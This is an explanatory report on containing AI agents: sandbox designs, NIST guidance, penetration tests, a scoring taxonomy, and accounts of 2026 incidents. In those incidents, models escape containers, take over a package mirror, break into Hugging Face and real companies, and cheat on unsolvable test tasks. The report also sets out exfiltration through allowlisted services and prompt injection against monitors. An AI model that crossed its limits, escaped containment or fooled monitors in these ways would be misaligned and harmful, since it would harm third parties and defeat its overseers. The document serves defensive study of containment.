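| Product | Barrier | Kernel visible inside | Functions within reach, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | user-space kernel | an imitation | 5 |
| E2B | microVM | its own | 7 |
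| microsandbox | microVM | its own | 11 |
| Daytona | container | the host's | 11 |
| Arrakis | microVM | its own | 12 |

The count shows how much configuration matters. Arrakis, for example, exposes a virtualisation interface to the code inside, and its count would drop to 11 without that interface. The count is not a ranking of safety, because code that can reach a function cannot always exploit it, and a successful attack on a microVM's own kernel does less damage than one on the host's.

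Update times vary even more. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public, but the products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new version. The self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same default release of Firecracker for 399 days. The software beneath microsandbox has no published vulnerabilities, but it also has no continuous public fuzzing (automated testing with malformed inputs), so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its record as unmeasured. They don't combine their results into one score because operators face different threats. They also leave out attacks through unpublished flaws, which a frontier model might find.

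### What NIST's container guide expects to find inside

The main US guide to containers is SP 800-190, which NIST (2017) finalised that September. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) summarises the guide and a companion report on Linux. SP 800-190 recommends safeguards at six levels: the image (the package of files from which a container starts), the registry that stores images, the orchestrator that starts and manages containers, the container itself, the host's operating system and the hardware.

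The companion report gives specific advice on preventing escapes, all of it sound for an agent's sandbox. Each container should have a list of permitted system calls and a list of forbidden ones that covers high-risk actions such as restarting the host. Containers should not be able to mount the system directories on which security depends, and people who run applications in containers should not have access to the software that enforces these rules.

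NIST expected the container to hold an application that the organisation's own developers had written, tested and approved, often a small component with one well-defined job. It also planned for escapes, particularly to protect other containers on the same host. But it suggested choosing the permitted system calls by type of application, and a coding agent has no fixed type. The agent may compile a program, run a database and start a web server in the same hour, so the list of permitted calls has to be long.

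The guide also relies on containers staying as they were when tested. To change the software, developers build and test a new image and replace the old container. An agent changes its container within minutes by installing packages and writing programs, so the container no longer matches the approved image. The operator can recover part of the benefit by destroying the container after each run and starting the next from the approved image, but the agent then has no lasting workspace, which limits the work it can do. Anthropic takes this approach for code that Claude runs in its chat product, where gVisor provides the isolation.

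*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., March 2026), a benchmark from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reported that frontier models could escape from containers with common weaknesses. A later update found that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the public version of the benchmark.

### Ways out through permitted services

An agent usually needs something from outside its sandbox. SC-7(5) requires denying traffic by default but leaves the exceptions to the operator, and each exception tends to give the agent more access than the operator intended.

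Cowork's rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's API because the product couldn't work without it. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could get Claude to send other files through this API to an attacker's account. The gateway let the files through because the destination was on the allowlist, and the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function that the permitted service offers.

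A permitted service may also have flaws that let an agent take it over, as OpenAI's package mirror did. Anthropic reports that its virtualisation software, gVisor and system-call filters have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy its engineers had written. This is one company's experience. A plausible explanation is that skilled attackers have spent years testing the widely used tools, while few people outside the company have examined a custom proxy.

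A default-deny design with a monitored gateway needs more than a short list of allowed addresses. The gateway has to be the only route out, and something outside the sandbox has to enforce that, because an agent can write a program that ignores proxy settings. The gateway also has to inspect the contents of requests so that it can allow downloads from a service but refuse uploads to it. To do this, it must decrypt the traffic, which makes the gateway an attractive target for attackers.

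The gateway should also check whose account each request uses. Anthropic's repaired proxy passes a request to the company's interface only if the request carries that session's token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The gateway should have as little access of its own as possible, because an agent that takes it over gains that access. Somebody also has to see the gateway's alerts soon enough to act on them.

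Limits on file access and egress are particularly valuable when the model has no reason to suspect an attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside destination. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the legitimate user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and egress would have protected the credentials.

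### What penetration testers found

Many agent systems lack even the simpler safeguards. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on commercial agent products in 2025.

One product was an assistant that diagnoses bugs in code repositories and proposes repairs. Anyone who could report a bug could plant instructions in the report and hide them from the developer who approved the job. The assistant could run only certain commands, but several had little-known features that made the restriction ineffective. Its container was also poorly isolated. From inside it, the testers could reach internal storage that held copies of other repositories, so an attack on one project could expose others.

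The other product let users design their own agents and add tools. It ran whatever code they supplied, on the assumption that they would add safeguards before using an agent for serious work. Its container had no limits on outgoing traffic and hardly any on system calls. The testers found certificates, details of internal services, and leftover data from earlier sessions that a later user might have been able to read. When they asked the agent for code to open an outside connection, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway.

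The testers then asked the developers what they had relied on. The first team argued that a user who submitted a bug report to the assistant had consented to everything the assistant then did. The team had also trusted its cloud infrastructure, which had hosted ordinary applications safely. But the infrastructure's monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside, and it raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

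Eykholt and colleagues recommend that operators treat all code an agent runs as untrusted. It should run under an unprivileged account, with kernel-enforced restrictions, a minimal image and outgoing connections only to authorised destinations. Access to tools should depend on the task, user and data instead of a general role. They also recommend mandatory access control, which no NIST baseline includes. Operators should check inputs and outputs, and log the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its effects on the system.

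Two tests can't show how common these weaknesses are, and the products may have changed since 2025. The team also reviewed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had many more defences, but the team found a related problem. OpenClaw can run its tools in containers, but its main session runs outside any sandbox by default, usually with all the user's privileges. An agent that has been misled could in principle switch off its own protections. The detailed allowlists also have rules at several levels that override one another, so users can easily misconfigure them. The team would rather have specialists supply hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call than expect every developer to become a security expert.

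### Scoring a container

The word "sandboxed" could describe nearly all these systems. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a more precise description. The taxonomy, which a developer published under that name in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- 0 means that nothing enforces a limit.
- 1 means that the agent can ignore or get round the limit.
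- 2 means that separate software enforces the limit and the agent can't bypass it from inside, though the operator can change it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a machine has no network connection at all.

A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how finely the operator can set each limit. An on/off switch gets 1, an allowlist gets 2, and rules that depend on the content of each request get 3.

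In an ordinary set-up, the coding agent from the earlier example runs in a container on a developer's Linux machine, with caps on memory and processor time. It can see only the project folder. A setting directs its traffic through a filtering proxy, but a direct route to the internet remains open. The developer has given it all their access keys, and the harness blocks a list of dangerous commands and logs the rest. The table applies the detailed rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* to this set-up.

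| Layer | Safeguard | Strength | Fineness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | container without a system-call filter | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Resource limits | caps that the kernel enforces | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Files | only the project folder visible | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Network | a proxy that programs can ignore | 1 | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | all keys readable | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Actions | a list of forbidden commands | 1 | 2 |
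| 7. Records | a log of every command | 2 | 2 |

The file restriction would normally score 3, but here it scores 2 because a layer can't be stronger than the container it depends on. The caps on memory and processor time keep their 3 because the host applies them from outside. The list of forbidden commands scores only 1, since an agent can usually achieve the same effect another way, as the IBM team found. If the harness asked a person for approval instead, the sixth layer would get no score, because the person would be the one enforcing the restriction. Certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001 also get no score.

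The weakest layers here are the network and the credentials. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. This container falls short on network and credentials. A microVM would raise the first score to 4 but leave those two unchanged. georgebuilds calls the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and readable credentials "a false sense of security". The developer would do better to keep the container, force all traffic through the proxy and move the keys to an outside service that adds them to approved requests.

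### What a score cannot show

The scale is coarse. Many container tools add a system-call filter by default, which would raise the first layer to 3, the same as gVisor, even though gVisor exposes much less of the host's kernel. Every microVM gets a 4, even if nobody has updated it for 399 days. The rules also leave room for disagreement. The score should be 0 when an agent can see the full set of credentials, but georgebuilds gives E2B a 1 for secrets that the agent can read freely.

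A system can also pass a test and still fail in use. Before its repair, Claude Cowork would probably have met the test for data theft, since it showed the agent only one folder, enforced an allowlist and kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. Files still left through a permitted service. The strength score does not cover this route, because it measures whether an agent can avoid the gateway, and here the files went through it.

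Most of the taxonomy's published scores come from product documentation, and under its scoring rules, such scores are preliminary. TechRadar points out two other gaps. No layer covers what happens after an escape, such as an emergency stop or the replacement of stolen credentials. The seventh layer rates the quality of the logs but not how quickly anybody learns of a problem. The advice for combining products is to take the highest score at each layer, which assumes that the products don't interfere with each other. Singh and colleagues warn that connecting two systems can create a new route across the boundary.

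Their own framework, in *AI Sandboxes* (June 2026), starts from the claim that somebody wants to make about a system and asks whether the evidence supports it. They list 15 dimensions of evidence, including containment, observability, reproducibility and the ability to stage attacks. Several, such as the realism of motors and sensors, matter only for robots and other physical systems. Each relevant dimension gets a grade of Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, or Unclear if the public evidence is insufficient. The claim as a whole can be no stronger than its weakest necessary part:

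L(D) = the minimum of e(d) over every dimension d that claim D needs

Here e(d) is the grade for one dimension and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have. One of the paper's examples is an agent that does well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with simulated websites and tools. The records may be complete and the results easy to repeat, so both dimensions are Strong. But the tests provide no evidence that the permission rules would restrain the agent in someone's real accounts. The claim that the agent is safe to use in real accounts therefore gets a grade of Absent, however well the agent performed. The developer can still claim that the agent completed the test tasks with the tools it had.

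The same reasoning applies if the owner of the container scored above claims that it can hold a frontier model that is trying to get out. A Strong grade for containment requires a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene, so good documentation alone would earn Moderate at best. If nobody has attacked the container, the evidence from attacks is Absent, and so is support for the claim, however good the logs are.

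The rule does not give a probability that the container will hold, and Singh and colleagues add that even a full set of Strong grades would not prove a claim. The result also depends on which dimensions the assessor considers necessary. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but somebody still has to check that the assessor follows these rules.

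Outsiders often lack the information to use either method. Working from public statements, TechRadar tried to score the environment OpenAI was using in July and mostly failed. It found no description of the isolation mechanism beyond "highly isolated", and nothing on resource limits or files. It gave the network a tentative score of 2. OpenAI's technical report supplies some of the missing facts, including the use of containers. Under Singh and colleagues' rule, anyone assessing a claim counts an Unclear grade as Absent, so an operator gets no credit for a barrier it does not describe.

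## What happened when frontier models left their test environments in 2026?

Between May and July 2026, agents got past several of these barriers in OpenAI's research environment, and the company later described how each safeguard had performed. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests that year. The test environment already had an open internet connection, so those models did not have to break out.

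### From the first alert to disclosure

OpenAI had warnings well before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet from runs that were meant to have no access, but the company did not yet understand what this meant for containment. On 26 June, agents running ExploitGym took administrator control of the package mirror using a previously unreported flaw and a credential that many workloads shared.

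A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, 27 June. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the mirror to move around the network. The on-call staff still advised, wrongly, that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept control of the mirror for another week. Their heavy use of it caused an outage late on 4 July, which set off a second alert on 5 July. This time the responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flawed function. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

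By 8 July agents had returned to the public internet through another previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt mirror. On 9 July two agents escaped their containers and took over the virtual machine underneath. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one of them from connecting to the internet directly, but it then went out through the mirror. Other agents had reached the internet through the mirror a day earlier, so stronger isolation around each run would not have been enough to keep them offline.

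The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. They found users' credentials that were already exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they exploited these together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the programs that process datasets for users, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, took part with its usual safeguards reduced, alongside the internal prototype.

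Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of the mirror's credentials, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. That same day, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, partly by exploiting a published Linux kernel flaw that was still unpatched on the machine they were using. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

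Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the alert of 27 June, the response to the outage and the detection on 19 July, so their analysis is little help in judging how OpenAI handled its alerts.

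### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The test's creators had already said that some might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI also found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox.

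An ordinary program usually returns an error when it can't finish a job, but OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. In many cases, this belief led them to keep attacking Hugging Face, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

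Test design is therefore part of containment. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget will keep looking for other routes, and the longer it looks, the more chances it has to find a flaw in the sandbox. SP 800-53 has no control for this because, when it was written, there was no reason to ask whether a workload's task was possible.

A better remedy than removing the unsolved tasks is for each task's author to show that a solution exists. A test of the most a model can do needs some tasks that no earlier model has solved, or it can't measure an improvement. OpenAI is also changing its training so that models earn rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

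### Which safeguards were in place

OpenAI had most of the relevant safeguards in some form. The table matches each safeguard to the nearest SP 800-53 entries, a comparison OpenAI's report does not make.

| Safeguard | Present before the incident? | How it fared | Entry in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, narrow credentials | No, many workloads shared one | Agents turned the shared credential into administrator access | AC-6, least privilege; AC-2(9), limits on shared accounts |
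| Control of indirect egress | Partly: direct connections were closed, but the mirror could reach the internet | The block on direct connections held on 9 July; agents left through the mirror | SC-7(5), deny by default |
| Isolation of each run | Yes, a container | Two agents escaped on 9 July | SC-39, process isolation |
| Alert handling | Yes | Staff investigated both early alerts but missed the wider problem | SI-4, monitoring; IR-4, incident handling |
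| Authority to stop a run | Unclear | The run continued after 27 June, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | IR-8, incident response plan |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Yes, but not on these evaluations | It did not run | None |

The shared credential is the clearest departure from the catalogue. Separate credentials would also have made it easier to identify and cut off an agent that misused its access. OpenAI could plausibly have said that it already met the catalogue's loose wording on egress and isolation, and it had tested the sandbox before use.

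IR-8 requires an incident response plan that assigns responsibility for responding, but it doesn't specify how much suspicion justifies stopping a run. The decision about whether to stop went wrong on 27 June. That decision is particularly hard in a cyber evaluation because an agent doing its job looks like an attacker. After tracing the alert to a hacking test, the responders may have assumed that the test fully explained it.

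### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now protects high-risk and untrusted workloads with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster that hosts it. These workloads may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled cache when a task requires it. The company removed the mirror from the environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services they can reach. High-risk code must also run in a virtual-machine sandbox.

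The two network layers only help if they fail separately. If both trust the same service, a flaw in that service opens both. An assessor could check for this by switching off one layer and attacking the other.

OpenAI also set a time limit for decisions about its most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, before this rule existed, the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. An auditor could check compliance fairly easily by comparing the time of each page with the time the run stopped.

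The 30 minutes start when the page is sent, and OpenAI aims to send it within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the attack on Hugging Face took days, but it may be too slow for a more capable model. OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the page.

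The alerts come from monitors that read the models' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation runs that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a different one.

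OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It paused some of its training to strengthen its research environment, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

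All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had built the environments. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models behaved differently once they were online:

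- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
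- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). In its view, the models had relied on what they were told and treated real systems as part of the exercise.

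In September Anthropic revised that judgement. It reran the models from various points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued to attack even when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

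Accurate instructions would have helped, but not enough. In a recreated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the recreation really was a simulation. Even so, a 30% failure rate would be unacceptable in a firewall, so an operator can't rely on the model's restraint as the main barrier.

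Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its internal security but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic now follows new practices and asks outside organisations to do the same if they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model. Testers verify this before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. A monitor given the limits of the exercise ends the run if the model crosses them.

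Anthropic also changed how it words a limit. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, and if it is false, a model may conclude that the internet it has found is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

Monitoring can miss incidents. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour, but one type that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Testers also cannot always seal the environment. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

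### One tester, four developers

The fault at Irregular affected at least four developers. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model, Muse Spark, internet access. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the incident was the issue Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

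In a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's model attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests. The company explained, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, that a fictional target in the test had the same name as the site's domain.

Google's incidents happened in May but became public only in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during one of Irregular's tests. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. In all three, it stopped after identifying the company as real. Irregular says it told the developers in late July.

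Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google said the incidents caused no harm and that it did not consider them misalignment. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. The claim about safety checks is true only if the check was Gemini's own decision to stop, because the network boundary had failed and Gemini had entered the companies' systems before it stopped. Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's reruns suggest that a model may not make the same decision every time.

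Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the testing company's account. The company normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known domain. It usually has only two or three days to run thousands of simulations, and it considers internet access essential to some realistic tests. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Both agree that there was a misunderstanding about how the tests were set up. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A written test plan stating whether internet access was on, and a connection attempt from inside the sandbox before each run, would probably have exposed the error.

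A review of a sample of runs probably would not have caught these incidents. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first review found 6 in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described misconfigurations with testing partners as unacceptable and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

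### Ordinary failures or a new threat?

Some security specialists see these incidents as familiar failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the OpenAI case as mainly a failure of containment and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. He draws the same lesson from Anthropic's first three incidents. This view has plenty of support. The causes include a shared credential, an unpatched kernel, an alert that nobody acted on and a connection that somebody forgot to close, all problems that security teams knew about long before AI agents existed. The Claude and Gemini models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

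Others think the threat is new. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the intrusion "different from anything we had handled before" because an autonomous system of agents had carried it out from start to finish. OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Companies whose defences have failed have some reason to describe the attack as extraordinary, and a company that sells conventional security has some reason to emphasise the fundamentals.

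Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas in OpenAI's case an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. In the tests Irregular ran, closing the internet connection would probably have prevented everything that followed. Anthropic and Irregular both think better use of known safeguards would have stopped most incidents of this kind.

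But these ordinary faults were dangerous only because an AI agent was running inside the environment. Irregular's open connection and OpenAI's shared credential would probably have done no harm with a conventional program. Operators often tolerate small faults like these because an attacker has to get in before exploiting them, but an agent is already inside.

The OpenAI case also shows the limits of fixing faults one at a time. After the July outage, the team found the compromise, closed the flaw, replaced the credentials and informed the vendor, which was a competent response by ordinary standards. Yet about a day after the evaluations resumed, agents got back on the internet through a flaw that nobody had reported. An operator running agents like these has to assume that they will eventually take over any service the sandbox can reach, and arrange the network so that doing so gives them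 no route to the internet.

This is still conventional security advice, and OpenAI considers least privilege, isolation and strong authentication as important as ever. But operators now have to expect a more skilled and persistent attacker inside the sandbox, and they have less time to respond. Irregular doubts that existing safeguards will be enough as models become stronger.

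## What does the new government guidance ask of training and testing environments?

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the most detailed official response to the summer's incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew partly on the centre's own experience of testing frontier models securely.

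The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Companies that deploy highly capable agents may also use the practices.

### What counts as a control incident

The practices deal with what the agencies call an SI control incident. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant actions without instruction, and these actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep people in charge. The policies can be implicit. An agent without email access that passes on a message through a calendar invitation may break no written rule, but it could still cause a control incident if the message was significant enough. A near-miss is an event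 that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An example might be an agent that finds an internet connection it should not have and does not use it.

The definition treats the AI system as the source of a control incident, whereas the affected system is usually seen as the target. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of SP 800-61, takes the usual view. It uses the definition from US federal law, in which an incident jeopardises information or a system.

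The same event in July was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Hugging Face could respond much as it would to any intruder, while OpenAI had to find out why its own agents had done something that nobody asked for.

The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and misuse of physical machinery, none of which has to involve a break-in. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, mentions a real case. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

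Under SP 800-61, though, an operator could already have treated an agent's escape as a cybersecurity incident. The second half of the federal definition also covers violations of security and acceptable use policies, and it doesn't specify who has to commit them. But the guide's examples all involve an attacker, so staff who learned from them would probably look for one.

The new definition is hardest to apply when the operator's instructions were wrong, as in the tests that Irregular ran. The agencies say that a model exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error may be a control incident, so the open internet connection would not rule out an incident. But a developer could argue that the model was following its instructions as it understood them. Anthropic gave up a similar view only after rerunning its models, and few operators would do that much work to classify an incident.

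### Why prompt injection falls outside the definition

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in an email, its action doesn't count as uninstructed. The agencies treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way.

There is a practical case for distinguishing prompt injections from control incidents. After a prompt injection, responders need to find the attacker's text and block the route it came through, and SP 800-61 already covers attackers. A control incident has no attacker, and its cause may be the model's training, an impossible task or a gap in the sandbox. Other copies of the model may also be doing the same thing.

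The Mitiga executive objects that this leaves out a large part of the risk from agents. The objection is strongest for deployed agents, which constantly read text from strangers. It also matters in a test, because the people who receive an alert have to contain the agent before they know whether it acted on hidden instructions. Most of the ten practices work in either case, because a gateway blocks the same connection whether or not hidden instructions led the agent to attempt it.

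### Prepare: practices 1 and 2

Practice 1 covers technical controls. The operator should give an agent only the access its task needs and route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. Where possible, the operator should also use single-use infrastructure and restrict the gateway with a strict allowlist. General security standards already contain equivalents of these controls, but other parts of the practice are more specific to agents.

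For example, agents should communicate with one another only through channels that the operator intended. OpenAI's agents discussed their tasks among themselves during the July incident. Single-use infrastructure also helps, because it prevents an agent from leaving notes on a machine for a later run.

Operators should also look for persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder keep or regain access after defenders think they have removed the intruder. The agencies are especially concerned about ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. If an agent did either, stopping the original run would no longer stop the agent.

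Under the rest of practice 1, agents should receive a clear statement of the task and its limits. The operator should have a policy for responding to defined scenarios, software that enforces the policy automatically, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. People and AI systems should attack the controls before the operator relies on them. The agencies list using AI to test controls near critical systems as an area for future work.

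Under Practice 2, the organisation should run drills, give outsiders a way to report incidents, and decide in advance which signs indicate a control incident and how to score its severity. The agencies also list severity scores as future work, and add that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents. Until there is a common scale, a company could justify doing less about an incident by giving it a low score.

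Under the guidance, an organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, though one assessment can cover several runs. The work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. An executive might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, but would have had clear authority to accept a delay.

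The agencies also recommend that independent external auditors and evaluators assess an organisation's controls, monitoring and incident detection. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. A specialist in frontier models may be better at understanding an agent's behaviour, while an incident response firm has more experience of tracing an intruder through a network. The July incident called for both skills. External reviewers also need a wider remit than the single week METR and Redwood examined.

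### Detect: practices 3 and 4

Practice 3 asks operators to define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions. A written boundary that excluded the package mirror would have let OpenAI's responders stop the run on 27 June without having to decide whether hacking was a normal part of a test of hacking.

Monitoring should cover the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. The National Law Review lists the agent's reasoning, outputs and trajectory (the sequence of steps it takes) among the things to monitor. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password stored where no legitimate task would take the agent. An agent that accesses one has probably crossed its boundary.

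Practice 4 protects the monitors. Agents should have no way to interfere with them or their logs, and operators should attack the monitors to find weaknesses. Operators should also treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Many monitors are language models, so an agent could use prompt injection against them.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone. The passage he quotes is about testing the controls, but the guidance on evidence supports his reading. It calls for people to verify the key facts of an incident and for cross-checks by models from outside the family of the model under investigation.

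The Mitiga executive points out that the four monitored layers don't include identity. Identity logs record which account or access token signed in to a service and what permissions it used. The service creates these records, so the agent can't write them. They can also show activity the harness misses. For example, if an agent writes a program that signs in to an outside service, the harness may record only the command that started the program.

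The agencies partly address this elsewhere by asking operators to limit access and revoke credentials, and ExecutiveGov notes that they cite a NIST report on protecting identity tokens. But limiting an agent's access doesn't create a record of how the agent used it. The omission matters a great deal once an agent escapes and finds someone else's credentials, though less in a sealed test, where the agent should hold few.

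### Respond: practices 5 and 6

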